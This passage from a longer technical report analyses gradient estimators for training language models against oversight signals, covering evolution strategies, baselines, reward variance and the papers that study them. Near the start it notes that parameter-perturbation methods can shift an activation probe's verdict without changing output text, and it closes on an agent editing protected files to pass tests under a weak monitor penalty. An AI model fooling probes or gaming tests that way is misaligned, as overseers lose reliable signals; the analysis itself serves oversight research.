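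The measure-valued derivative also works where both the pathwise and the score-function estimators fail. Suppose the checking agent has a cap of θ = 20 minutes, and the overseer passes any check that lasts at least 10. The pass rate is 1 − 10/θ, so its true slope is 10/θ² = 0.025 per minute. The pathwise estimate is 0, and the score-function estimate averages −0.025. In the measure-valued derivative, the + distribution is a check of exactly 20 minutes, which always passes, and the − distribution is the agent's current behaviour, which passes half the time. With k = 1/20, the estimate averages (1 − 0.5)/20 = 0.025, which matches the true slope.

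The method requires too many runs to be practical for large models. It takes two evaluations per parameter, and Fu notes that a parameter affecting T random choices can require 2T runs. Every parameter of a language model can affect every token, so a 1,000-token answer could require 2,000 runs for each of several billion parameters.

In small systems the extra runs can greatly reduce noise. Krishnamurthy shows that the variance of the score-function estimator grows in proportion to the length of the simulation, while that of the measure-valued estimator stays bounded. With common random numbers, the two simulated histories eventually merge, after which they add nothing to the estimated difference. But part of the score-function estimator's disadvantage comes from omitting a baseline. In *Likelihood Ratio Gradient Estimation for Steady-State Parameters*, Glynn and Olvera-Cravioto (2019) study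 rewards averaged over a long run of a system in which the influence of past states gradually fades. Subtracting the true long-run average from the reward keeps the size of the estimate bounded. This result does not extend to a single verdict on a whole episode, because the verdict's variation need not shrink as the episode gets longer.

### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies (ES) apply the score-function idea to the parameters instead of the behaviour. The developer makes G copies of the policy, adds Gaussian noise σεᵢ to all the parameters of each copy, collects their rewards Rᵢ, and computes

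estimate = (1/(Gσ)) Σ Rᵢ εᵢ

The factor ε/σ is the score of the Gaussian noise. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Agentic ESOpt* that the ES estimate is unbiased for a smoothed objective, the average reward of policies near θ. Its bias as an estimate of the original gradient is proportional to σ², so σ acts like the step size in finite differences. The signal only has to be a number. Because the noise smooths the objective, ES can also train a policy that uses greedy decoding or top-p sampling, which violate the conditions for the score-function estimator.

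When the judge is a probe on the policy's activations, ES, finite differences and SPSA all include a part of the gradient that the score-function estimator omits, because each perturbed policy supplies its own activations. Following that part can change the probe's output without changing the text. A developer who relies on the omission to protect the probe would lose that protection by switching to any of these methods.

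ES also saves memory because it needs no backpropagation. Zheng and colleagues trained language-model agents with Agentic ESOpt, a version of ES that gradually reduces σ. Their main comparison with reinforcement learning uses Sudoku puzzles with 5, 10 or 15 empty cells. The agent, a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters, fills at most one cell per turn and gets a reward of 1 only if it solves the whole puzzle. There are 32 training puzzles and 32 evaluation puzzles for each number of empty cells. In every ES update, 32 perturbed models attempt the same 32 puzzles, so no perturbation gets a high reward merely because its puzzles were easier.

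| Puzzles solved (%) | 5 cells | 10 cells | 15 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.5 | 31.3 | 10.4 |
| PPO | 90.6 | 56.3 | 0.0 |
| GRPO, better of two settings | 85.4 | 67.7 | 40.6 |
| ES with constant σ | 85.4 | 55.2 | 42.7 |
| Agentic ESOpt | 89.6 | 62.5 | 53.1 |

Agentic ESOpt needed 8.4 GB of GPU memory, while GRPO needed 58.9 GB. On the longest puzzles, it trained in 9.4 hours, compared with 19 for GRPO, and used slightly less computation. The weaker GRPO setting, which used top-p sampling during training, solved 30.2% of the 15-cell puzzles. The bias from truncated sampling could explain this low score, but so could less varied attempts.

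The method also beat GRPO in mathematics and document questions that required tools, by 8.3 percentage points on average with about half the computation. On four GPUs, it raised the success rate of a 27-billion-parameter web agent from 29.5% to 36.2%. The web experiment has no comparison with GRPO because full-parameter reinforcement learning was impractical on that hardware.

### Perturbing parameters and the length of an episode

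Zheng and colleagues argue that the advantage of ES should grow as episodes get longer. The score of an episode is the sum of the scores of its actions, so with one verdict at the end, the variance of the policy gradient grows roughly in proportion to the number of actions. ES draws one perturbation for the whole episode, so its formula has no such sum. The argument depends on the verdict being only weakly related to any single action and on other sources of difficulty being comparable. Zheng and colleagues do not claim that the total noise of ES is independent of length, since success can also become rarer in longer episodes.

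The Sudoku results give this argument only weak support. The argument applies equally to ES with a constant σ, which should therefore gain steadily on GRPO as the puzzles get longer. Instead, it ties GRPO at 5 cells, trails by 12.5 percentage points at 10 and leads by 2.1 at 15. ES leads clearly at 15 cells only with the schedule for σ, which is unrelated to the number of actions.

The constant-σ runs also used a smaller perturbation for the longest puzzles, with σ = 0.001 for 5 and 10 cells and 0.0005 for 15. Halving σ quadruples the 1/σ² factor in the variance, while going from 5 to 15 cells only triples the minimum number of turns. Longer puzzles probably need smaller perturbations because the perturbed model must get every move right. If so, ES avoids the sum over actions, but its variance still grows with episode length because σ has to shrink.

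The evidence is also limited. A lead of 12.5 points is four puzzles out of 32, and the reported spread covers three repeated evaluations rather than repeated training runs. Longer puzzles are also harder, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of length.

For oversight, collecting the verdicts may take the most resources. The comparison gave ES and GRPO roughly equal computation, but ES used 1,024 verdicts per update and GRPO used 256. A Sudoku checker needs very little computation to produce these verdicts, but if a person needed a minute for each one, 100 updates would take about 1,700 hours with ES and 430 with GRPO.

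Surprisingly, 32 perturbations are enough to train 4 billion parameters. So few random directions capture only a tiny part of the gradient, so the cosine of the angle between the update and the true gradient is at most about 0.00009. ES can therefore succeed only if the reward is insensitive to almost all the other directions in which the update moves. Zheng and colleagues suggest that useful perturbations are more common around stronger models. On 15-cell puzzles, increasing the number of perturbations from 8 to 16 raised the 4-billion-parameter model's final success rate from 3.0% to 22.9%, but left a 9-billion-parameter model at 30.2%.

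They also cite a finding that ES makes parameters drift at random in directions irrelevant to the objective, which raises concerns that a model may lose earlier abilities. This drift can change behaviour that the reward does not measure, and the training signal gives no gradient to correct it.

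## What baselines remove and what they leave

Baselines are the usual way to reduce noise in the score-function estimator, and they need no extra verdicts. The developer subtracts the baseline from the reward to get the advantage, then multiplies each score by it.

Suppose a judge marks essays out of 100, and every essay from the current policy gets between 80 and 84. Without a baseline, each update strongly raises the probability of whatever the policy wrote, and the small differences in quality emerge only after averaging over many essays. Subtracting a baseline of 82 leaves advantages between −2 and 2, so essays that score below 82 become less likely and those that score above it become more likely.

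### Why the mean stays the same

Let R be the reward of a rollout, S its score and b the baseline. If the developer fixes b before the policy writes anything, then

E[(R − b)S] = E[RS] − b E[S] = E[RS]

because the score averages zero. The baseline can also be random, as long as it is independent of the rollout once the prompt is given, since E[bS] is then E[b]E[S], which is zero again. It may therefore depend on the prompt, on past training or on other rollouts.

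The same argument works for each token, given the text before it. A token's baseline may use everything the policy wrote before it, but not the token itself or anything the token influences. Using each rollout's own reward as its baseline is an extreme violation and makes every advantage zero.

### The baseline with the least variance

Since b does not affect the mean, the baseline with the least variance is the one that minimizes the average squared estimate:

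E[(R − b)²S²] = E[R²S²] − 2b E[RS²] + b² E[S²]

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

b* = E[RS²] / E[S²]

The baseline that minimizes variance, b*, is the average reward with each rollout weighted by its squared score, S². Any other baseline b adds (b − b*)² E[S²] to the variance. With many parameters, S² is the squared length of the score vector.

For the one-logit policy, the score is 1 − p after an acceptable answer and −p after an unacceptable one. Then E[RS²] = p(1 − p)² and E[S²] = p(1 − p), so b* = 1 − p. The variance with any baseline b is p(1 − p)(1 − p − b)², which is zero at b = b*. With that baseline, the advantage is p for an acceptable answer and −(1 − p) for an unacceptable one. In both cases, multiplying the advantage by the score gives the true gradient, p(1 − p).

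This perfect baseline is useless in practice because setting it requires knowing p, and a developer who knows p can calculate p(1 − p) without any rollouts. A real model also has many acceptable answers with different score vectors, and a single baseline generally cannot cancel the noise from all of them.

The usual choice is the mean reward, which here is p. It gives a variance of p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)².

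| Variance of one estimate | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 0.0097 | 0.0625 | 0.0009 |
| Mean reward, b = p | 0.0095 | 0 | 0.0576 |
| Least-variance baseline, b = 1 − p | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At p = 0.01, using the mean reward as the baseline cuts the variance by only 2%. The best baseline is 0.99, so moving from 0 to 0.01 barely helps. Almost all the noise comes from whether a batch contains a rare success, and the mean-reward baseline only lowers that success's advantage from 1 to 0.99.

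At p = 0.9, using the mean reward as the baseline makes the variance 64 times larger than using no baseline. The best baseline is 0.1, which differs by 0.8 from the mean reward but by only 0.1 from 0, the equivalent of no baseline. Without a baseline, a success contributes 0.1 and a failure contributes 0, so most estimates are close to the true gradient of 0.09. With a baseline of 0.9, a success contributes 0.01 and a failure contributes 0.81. The average is still 0.09, but most of it now comes from the 10% of rollouts that fail. In this example, using the mean reward as the baseline reduces the variance only when p is below two-thirds.

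The plain estimator does well at p = 0.9 only because the overseer happened to code failure as 0. Its variance would be 0.0729 if success earned 0 and failure −1, and 9.2 if they earned 11 and 10. With the mean reward as the baseline, the variance is 0.0576 under all three codings, because the subtraction cancels any constant added to every reward.

*Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* (Keane and Gao, 2022) gives conditions under which the expected reward is the best baseline. The main condition is that the squared score is the same for every action the policy could take at that point. The one-logit policy meets this condition only at p = 0.5. Keane and Gao expect it almost never to hold exactly, and they show that the optimal baseline can be arbitrarily better than the expected reward. In their tests, however, the expected reward usually reduced the variance about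 as much as the optimal baseline did.

### Learned value functions and group averages

The expected reward is unknown, so PPO estimates it with a value function, or critic, which is typically a copy of the language model that outputs a single number. The critic predicts the final reward from the text so far, and training reduces the squared error of that prediction.

Subtracting the critic's current prediction gives each token its own advantage. If a proof goes wrong halfway through, the later tokens get advantages close to zero, because a good critic already predicts failure by then.

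An inaccurate critic can add noise to the gradient, but it does not bias it as long as the advantage uses the full observed reward. Some versions of PPO replace part of that reward with the critic's later predictions, which reduces noise but introduces bias if those predictions are wrong.

Because the baseline leaves the mean gradient unchanged, the critic can use information that the policy lacks. In *LE CRITIQUE*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) gave critics either the correct answer or the other rollouts for the same prompt with their rewards. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on reasoning puzzles, program prediction and Sudoku. Training reward was highest with the informed critic in all four comparisons, each averaged over two or three runs. Its advantage over the ordinary critic was largest in Sudoku, where judging a half-filled grid without the solution means solving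 much of the puzzle. In program prediction, the ordinary critic did slightly worse than a plain group average.

GRPO uses such a group average and needs no critic. For each prompt it samples K rollouts and computes

GRPO: Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where R̄ is the group's mean reward. The leave-one-out method uses the mean of the other K − 1 rewards:

Leave-one-out: Aᵢ = Rᵢ − bᵢ, with bᵢ = (sum of the other rewards) / (K − 1)

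The leave-one-out baseline is independent of rollout i, so it is unbiased. The group mean contains the rollout's own reward, which violates the condition. Apart from GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which changes how much each prompt counts, the violation is harmless:

Rᵢ − R̄ = Rᵢ − [Rᵢ + (K − 1)bᵢ]/K = ((K − 1)/K)(Rᵢ − bᵢ)

In the date-sorting example, three of eight programs passed. With the group mean as the baseline, a passing program has an advantage of 0.625 and a failing one −0.375. With a leave-one-out baseline, the values are 0.714 and −0.429. Each group-mean value is 7/8 of its leave-one-out counterpart, so using the group mean is equivalent to lowering the learning rate by 12.5%. With two rollouts per prompt, using the group mean halves the effective learning rate.

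Estimating the baseline from a few rollouts adds noise. For the one-logit policy at p = 0.5, averaging eight rollouts gives a gradient estimate with a relative standard deviation of 35% without a baseline and 19% with leave-one-out. Using the true mean as the baseline would reduce it to zero. Venkatraman and colleagues also propose a weighted mixture of the leave-one-out mean and the critic's prediction, with the weight chosen so that the mixture best predicts the observed rewards.

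### The Optimal Token Baseline

Group averages count every rollout equally, whereas the least-variance formula weights each one by its squared score. Computing that weight exactly for every token would require a separate backward pass through the model. In *The Optimal Token Baseline*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) approximate the weight using probabilities the model has already computed.

For token t of a rollout, let W be the running total of the squared scores of all tokens up to t. With a single reward at the end, the baseline for that position is

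B = (sum of R × W over the group) / (sum of W over the group)

This is the formula for b* with the running total in place of S². A rollout with many improbable tokens has a large W, so its reward gets more weight.

The derivation relies on several approximations. The exact solution contains products of the scores of different tokens, and computing them would require storing a vector with billions of entries for every token. Li and colleagues assume that the scores within a rollout point in similar directions, which lets the sum of squared scores replace those products. They leave out later tokens on the assumption that these contribute about equally in every rollout. Finally, they replace each token's squared score with

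1 − 2π(chosen token) + Σ π(v)², summed over the vocabulary

where π is the probability the model gave each token. With only two possible tokens, this is 0.0002 if the model writes one that had a probability of 0.99, and 1.96 if it writes one that had a probability of 0.01.

The assumption about directions cannot hold on average. A token's score averages zero given the text before it, so the inner product of two tokens' scores also averages zero. The baseline is therefore optimal only for a simplified problem. The group estimate also includes the rollout's own reward, as GRPO's does, but here the resulting shrinkage varies with the rollout's share of the total weight instead of being a constant factor, so it introduces a bias. Li and colleagues call this bias negligible because it shrinks as 1/K, but it may not be small with four rollouts.

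The case for the method therefore rests on its experiments. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base to solve mathematics problems in text, and Qwen2.5-7B to solve them with up to five rounds of Python. A rule-based checker provided the reward, and every method used 16 rollouts per prompt. The table gives each method's best AIME score during training, averaged over 32 attempts per question. AIME is an American mathematics competition.

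| Score (%) | Text, 2024 | Text, 2025 | Python, 2024 | Python, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.4 | 25.3 | 27.6 | 18.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 29.0 | 24.4 | 25.0 | 20.1 |
| Least-variance baseline, one per rollout | 33.1 | 30.1 | 30.6 | 21.2 |
| Optimal Token Baseline | 37.3 | 30.3 | 41.5 | 28.1 |

Training with the competing methods eventually collapsed: the gradient suddenly grew much larger and accuracy dropped. In the Python experiments, most collapsed within about 100 steps. The scores therefore partly reflect how long each method trained before failing. The strongest competitor with Python was SimpleTIR, which filters out invalid rollouts and scored 37.9% and 26.7%.

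Li and colleagues also varied the group size and found that the Optimal Token Baseline performed about as well with 4 rollouts per prompt as with 32, while using 66% fewer tokens in the text experiment and 68% fewer in the Python one. Both group sizes used the new baseline, so this does not show that 4 rollouts with it match 32 with GRPO. If verdicts are hard to obtain, needing an eighth as many per prompt matters more than using fewer tokens.

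### Errors within mixed groups

When all rollouts for a prompt get the same reward, every group-relative advantage is zero, so the group contributes nothing to the update. In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore study only mixed groups, which contain at least one success and one failure. They compare the group-relative advantage, R − R̄, with the ideal one, R − p.

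Over all groups, R̄ averages p, so the error averages zero. Over mixed groups alone, R̄ averages

(p − p^K) / (1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K)

For a success rate of p = 0.1 and a group size of K = 8, the expected mean of a mixed group is 0.176. A mixed group has at least one success, so its mean is at least 0.125, which is above the policy's success rate. The advantage in mixed groups is therefore too low on average when p is below one half and too high when p is above one half. Despite their paper's title, Yang and colleagues state that this bias is conditional on the group being mixed and that the unconditional bias is zero.

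Their formulas also give the average advantage of correct and incorrect answers separately:

| p = 0.1, K = 8 | Ideal | All groups | Mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.900 | 0.788 | 0.788 |
| Incorrect answer | −0.100 | −0.088 | −0.168 |

The shortfall in credit for correct answers to hard prompts, which Yang and colleagues emphasize, comes almost entirely from the factor (K − 1)/K. That factor applies to every prompt and disappears with a leave-one-out baseline. Considering only mixed groups mainly changes the penalty for incorrect answers.

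When advantages are not divided by the standard deviation, this conditional error does not change the direction of training. The excluded groups contribute nothing, so excluding them only divides a prompt's average gradient by the fraction of its groups that are mixed. If the developer replaces the excluded groups with groups from other prompts, hard prompts appear less often by the same factor, so the balance between prompts stays the same. Resampling one prompt until its group is mixed would change that balance.

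Yang and colleagues propose a correction that compares a prompt's success rate with a running average of the policy's performance. On harder prompts it increases the weight of correct answers and reduces that of incorrect ones, and on easier prompts it does the opposite. Added to GRPO, it raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5% to 48.7% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and from 49.6% to 52.5% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Replacing the running average with fixed thresholds of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 gave the smaller model scores of 47.8% to 48.1%. These gains do not show that the correction works by removing a bias, because it also directs training toward hard prompts, which could raise scores even if the original gradient were unbiased.

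### Less noise or slower commitment

Baselines are usually valued because they reduce variance. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, argue that a baseline also determines how quickly a policy commits to what it has already tried. A low baseline makes most advantages positive, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat whatever it just did, while a high baseline makes most of them negative and moves the policy away from its recent choices.

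Most of Chung and colleagues' results concern the natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient to account for how strongly each parameter affects the policy's probabilities. For the one-logit policy, it divides the gradient by p(1 − p), so a rare outcome produces a very large step. With a fixed baseline of −1, even an unacceptable answer has a positive advantage. In 100 simulations at each of three step sizes, the policy settled on the unacceptable answer 5%, 14% and 22% of the time as the step size increased.

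To separate the effect of commitment from that of variance, they compared baselines equally far above and below b*, which give the same variance. In their example, a policy chooses among three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and starts with 88% of its probability on the worst one. With a baseline 0.5 below b*, some of the 15 runs settled on the action worth 0.7, while with a baseline 0.5 above b*, every run reached the best action.

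Some runs with b* also settled on the wrong action. Chung and colleagues prove that this can happen because b* can fall below 0.7, and trying the second-best action then makes the policy more likely to choose that action again. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 has higher variance, but every update favours the best action, and the policy reaches it with probability 1.

Mei and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, explain why the expected reward works well as a baseline for the natural gradient. Suppose all rewards are positive and the policy happens to choose a mediocre action many times in a row. Without a baseline, each repetition raises that action's parameter by at least a fixed amount, and the probability of choosing anything else falls exponentially, which can be fast enough that the policy never tries another action.

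When the baseline is the expected reward, the advantage of an action that is sampled repeatedly shrinks as the policy becomes more certain of it, because the expected reward approaches that action's reward. The probability of choosing a different action then falls no faster than 1/t after t repetitions, which is slow enough that the policy eventually tries every action. Mei and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the best action with probability 1. The variance of the updates is unbounded with or without the baseline, so lower variance cannot explain the difference the baseline makes.

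Convergence can be slow, however. In a simulation with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, the policy began with 88% of its probability on an action worth 0.95, while the best action was worth 0.97. It needed about 8 million updates to move away from the worse action. The proof also assumes that the developer knows the true expected reward.

These results show that variance alone does not determine whether training succeeds, because each update also changes what the policy samples next. They apply less directly to language models, which are usually trained with the ordinary gradient and limits on the size of each update. With the ordinary gradient, the variance in the two-action example is bounded, and Chung and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the better action, although in practice a negative baseline can leave it stuck for a long time. Li and colleagues attribute their stable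 training to lower variance, but their baseline also changed which tokens each update reinforced, so their experiments do not separate the two explanations.

### How many rollouts variance reduction can save

Reusing earlier gradient estimates can also reduce variance. After each update, the developer estimates how much the gradient has changed and adds that change to the previous estimate. They use the same rollouts to estimate the gradient at the old and new policies, so much of the noise cancels, as it does with common random numbers.

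At least one of the two policies did not generate these rollouts, so its estimate needs importance weights. Each weight is a rollout's probability under that policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. These weights can have infinite variance. *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient* (Paczolay, Papini and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy that draws its action from a normal distribution, whose weights have infinite variance when the new standard deviation is at least √2 times the old one. The paper's method, DEF-PG, keeps the weights bounded by drawing rollouts from a mixture of the two policies, a technique called defensive importance sampling.

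Theorists compare such methods by sample complexity, the number of rollouts needed to reach an accuracy ε:

| Goal | Plain policy gradient | With reused gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient no larger than ε | ε⁻⁴ | ε⁻³ |
| Average reward within ε of the best, under an extra assumption | ε⁻³ | about ε⁻² |

The first row comes from Paczolay and colleagues. Halving ε takes 16 times as many rollouts with the plain method and 8 times as many with DEF-PG. They also prove these rates are the best possible in a model where the learner observes only rewards and scores. The proof does not cover ordinary reinforcement learning, where the learner also observes states and actions.

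The second row is from Cesani, Papini and Restelli's *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* (2026). Their extra assumption, weak gradient domination, is that a policy with a small gradient must be nearly as good as the best one. They prove that even under this assumption, every algorithm needs at least order ε⁻² rollouts in the worst case, so their method is optimal up to logarithmic factors and episode length.

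A baseline lowers the constant in these bounds but does not generally improve the exponent. The bounds also don't show how hard it is to learn when success is rare. At p = 0.01, the one-logit policy has a gradient of 0.0099, so it meets the goal of a gradient below 0.01 while failing 99% of the time. For the other goal, weak gradient domination requires 1 − p to be at most a constant times p(1 − p), plus a fixed allowance. Without that allowance, the constant must be at least 1/p, which is 100 at p = 0.01 and grows without limit as p approaches 0.

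### The contrast a baseline cannot supply

Any reward can be split into the average for its prompt and the rollout's deviation from that average. A baseline can remove the average, but the deviations have to come from the signal. The one-logit policy shows this exactly. Its score is R − p, so the leave-one-out gradient estimate for a group simplifies to

(1/(K − 1)) Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)²

The sample variance of the verdicts is 0.268 for three passes out of eight, 0.125 for one pass, and zero for eight identical verdicts. Variation within the group limits graded signals too. If a monitor rates every rollout between 0.970 and 0.972, subtracting the group mean removes the shared 0.97 and leaves advantages of at most 0.002. A more accurate baseline would not increase the difference in advantage between the best and worst rollouts.

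## Signals that barely separate the policy's own outputs

When a monitor rates all of the policy's outputs between 0.970 and 0.972, the true gradient is small, so neither more rollouts nor a better baseline would help. The gradient is the covariance between the reward and the score (the gradient of the output's log-probability), so the reward's standard deviation across the policy's outputs limits the gradient's size. The monitor's ratings of outputs the policy never writes don't affect the gradient.

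### Reward variance and the variance of the estimate

Reward variance measures how much the reward differs among the outputs the current policy is likely to produce for one prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independent outputs. The variance of the gradient estimate is a separate quantity that measures noise. Developers want high reward variance and low estimate variance. The one-logit policy with a 0/1 reward has both at p = 0.5, where the reward variance reaches its maximum of 0.25 and a mean-reward baseline removes all the noise.

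Low reward variance can arise in two ways. The signal may give all outputs similar numbers, or it may give a few rare outputs very different ones. For the one-logit policy:

| | Small gap | Rare gap |
|---|---|---|
| Possible rewards | 0.98 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Probability of the higher reward | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| Reward variance | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| True gradient | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| Rollouts for a 10% relative error, leave-one-out baseline | about 15 | about 1,000,000 |

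With the small gap, the noise shrinks along with the gradient, so multiplying every reward by 50 restores the full gradient of 0.25 without increasing the relative noise. Multiplying rewards doesn't help with the rare gap, because the policy still produces the better output only once in 10,000 attempts.

Rescaling only partly compensates for small gaps. If a signal separates good from bad outputs by 1 on one prompt and by 0.002 on another, with p = 0.5 for both, the gradients are 0.25 and 0.0005. A higher learning rate multiplies both, so the second prompt still supplies only 0.2% of the total. GRPO avoids this by dividing each group's rewards by their standard deviation, but this also magnifies any error in the judge's third decimal place.

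Many developers also penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point. They subtract λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For the one-logit policy, the best log-odds under this penalty are the starting log-odds plus the reward gap divided by λ. With λ = 0.05 and a gap of 0.002, training that starts at p = 0.5 ends at p = 0.51, however long it runs. With a gap of 1, it ends very close to p = 1.

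### The vanishing-gradient theorem

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a version of this for language models. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the expected gradient for one prompt satisfies

length of gradient ≤ 6 L γ σ^(2/3)

Here L is the number of tokens in the output, σ is the standard deviation of the reward, and γ is the most the model's logits can move per unit of a small change in the parameters. A thousandfold drop in σ lowers the bound a hundredfold. The average reward does not appear in the formula, so the gradient can vanish while the policy is still performing badly.

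The covariance argument gives a tighter bound. Each token's score has an average squared length of at most γ², and the inner products between different tokens' scores average zero, so the root-mean-square length of the whole score is at most √L γ. The gradient's length is therefore at most √L γ σ, a bound proportional to σ.

The theorem also covers PPO, with an extra term in the bound for how far the policy has moved since the last batch of rollouts. That term is zero at the start of each round of updates.

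Razin and colleagues measured how often the problem occurs on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation tasks, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three datasets contained many prompts with a low average reward and almost no reward variance. One was NarrativeQA, which asks questions about a passage. Before fine-tuning, the model often continued the passage instead of answering, so nearly all its outputs got the same low reward. Across NarrativeQA prompts, the initial standard deviation of the reward correlated at 0.48 with the size of the change in average reward under PPO, but at only 0.05 under supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers.

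Razin and colleagues ruled out noisy gradient estimates as the explanation for those results by using classification tasks with so few labels that they could calculate the exact gradient. They first trained each network to spread its probability over several labels, then rewarded a single label. For some examples, the rewarded label was one the network had learned to avoid. Reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on these examples in a reasonable time, while supervised learning succeeded quickly. They also proved that, in a simplified linear model, reinforcement learning needs time of at least order 1/σ², compared with order ln(1/σ) for supervised learning.

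The usual adjustments to PPO didn't help on NarrativeQA. With default settings, its training reward averaged 0.101. Learning rates 10, 100 and 1,000 times higher gave between 0.012 and 0.053, and sampling more randomly or adding an entropy bonus also lowered the reward. All these runs used the Adam optimizer, which rescales the gradient of the whole batch and so leaves each prompt's share of it unchanged.

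Supervised fine-tuning before PPO raised the reward to 0.537. A version with 1% of the labelled prompts and 40% of the training steps reached 96% of that. Part of the gain came directly from the demonstrations, but PPO also improved the reward 5 to 18 times as much after supervised fine-tuning as without it. If a signal gives all of the policy's current outputs the same rating, a few demonstrations may therefore be more useful to the developer than many more ratings.

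### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, the share of output pairs that it ranks in the right order. Accuracy ignores the size of the gaps, and the gradient depends on them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, worked out what this means for training time. They proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

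(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The average is taken over the training prompts under the initial policy. The bound applies to both the reward used in training and the true reward it stands in for. The proof shows that the initial gradient and the higher derivatives are all small, so the policy stays in the flat region for a long time. A small initial gradient alone would not prove the bound, because the gradient could grow quickly once training started.

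The result gives a minimum delay, and the actual delay can be much longer. If a developer divides all rewards by 100, the variance falls by a factor of 10,000 and the bound rises about 22-fold, but the one-logit policy without a KL penalty takes exactly 100 times as long to train. Time here means the total distance covered by infinitesimal steps at a fixed learning rate, so a higher learning rate can offset a uniform change of scale.

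The paper's second theorem compares two reward models. The first ranks every pair of outputs correctly but gives nearly equal rewards to everything the policy is likely to write, and training with it can take arbitrarily long. The second gives one good output a much higher reward than the rest and may rank every other pair wrongly. If it does, then with n possible outputs it ranks only n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs correctly, an accuracy of 2/n, or 0.2% for 1,000 outputs. Yet the training time needed to raise the true reward is at most proportional to one over the good output's initial probability, so training is fast if the policy already produces that output reasonably often.

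A third theorem shows that the better of two reward models can depend on the initial policy. If each model rewards a different good output, the policy learns faster from the one that rewards the output it already tends to produce.

All three theorems assume exact gradients. The time bound covers language models in general, but the two comparisons assume a tabular policy, which has a separate parameter for every possible output. In a real language model, outputs share parameters, so reinforcing one answer also changes the probability of similar ones.

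Razin and colleagues tested the theory by training the language model Pythia-2.8B on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. A strong existing reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward. They trained five weaker reward models to imitate its preferences, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy's own outputs. They also built a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true reward's scores without changing their order. All the rewards were on a common scale.

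| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, 100% own outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Learned, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Learned, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
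| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Measured by the true reward, the policy trained on the compressed reward improved much more slowly than policies trained on less accurate reward models. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the learned models even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself, but that lead did not last. With longer training, the true reward levels off sooner under a learned model and may fall, because the policy starts to exploit the model's mistakes.

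Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs, and 0.94 with a measure combining the two. Six models is a small sample, and the negative correlation is due in large part to the compressed reward, which Razin and colleagues designed to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly. The experiment shows that accuracy can be a poor predictor of how quickly a reward model improves the policy, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

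High reward variance is not enough to improve the true reward either. In a second experiment with four public reward models and several policies, the best reward model differed from policy to policy. RM-Gemma-2B, which scored lowest on a standard accuracy benchmark, produced the highest reward variance for every policy and the largest gains in its own reward, but those gains did not carry over to the true reward.

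How much accuracy matters also depends on how the developer uses the signal. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest rating. Only the ranking matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. A monitor can therefore be excellent at choosing among finished answers even if a policy trained on its ratings would improve slowly.

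### A small penalty beside a task reward

Developers usually add an oversight signal to a reward for completing the task, so the signal's influence on the policy gradient depends on how much it varies across the policy's outputs compared with the task reward.

Suppose a coding agent gets a reward of 1 when it passes its tests and 0 when it fails, and it passes half the time. A monitor subtracts 0.1 when the agent edits a protected file, which happens in 2% of rollouts. The task reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, while the penalty has one of 0.1 × √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.014, about 36 times smaller.

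Suppose the policy has one logit for passing the tests and another for editing the file, and the two events are independent. The true gradient is 0.25 for the first logit and −0.1 × 0.02 × 0.98 = −0.00196 for the second. The task reward does not change the second gradient on average, but it adds noise. An edit has an advantage of about +0.4 in a rollout that passes and about −0.6 in one that fails, and the penalty shows only in the difference between these two sizes.

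| Gradient for the file-editing logit | Penalty alone | Penalty and task reward |
|---|---|---|
| True gradient | −0.00196 | −0.00196 |
| Variance of one estimate, mean-reward baseline | 0.00018 | 0.00508 |
| Rollouts for a 10% relative error | 4,700 | 132,000 |
| Edits among those rollouts | 94 | 2,645 |

The task reward accounts for 96% of the variance and increases the number of rollouts needed 28-fold. A baseline cannot remove this noise, because nobody knows in advance whether a given rollout will pass. Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 1 helps more, cutting the number needed from 132,000 to about 6,000.

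Independence is a favourable assumption. If editing the file makes the agent more likely to pass, the gradient for the editing logit becomes

0.02 × 0.98 × (increase in pass rate − 0.1)
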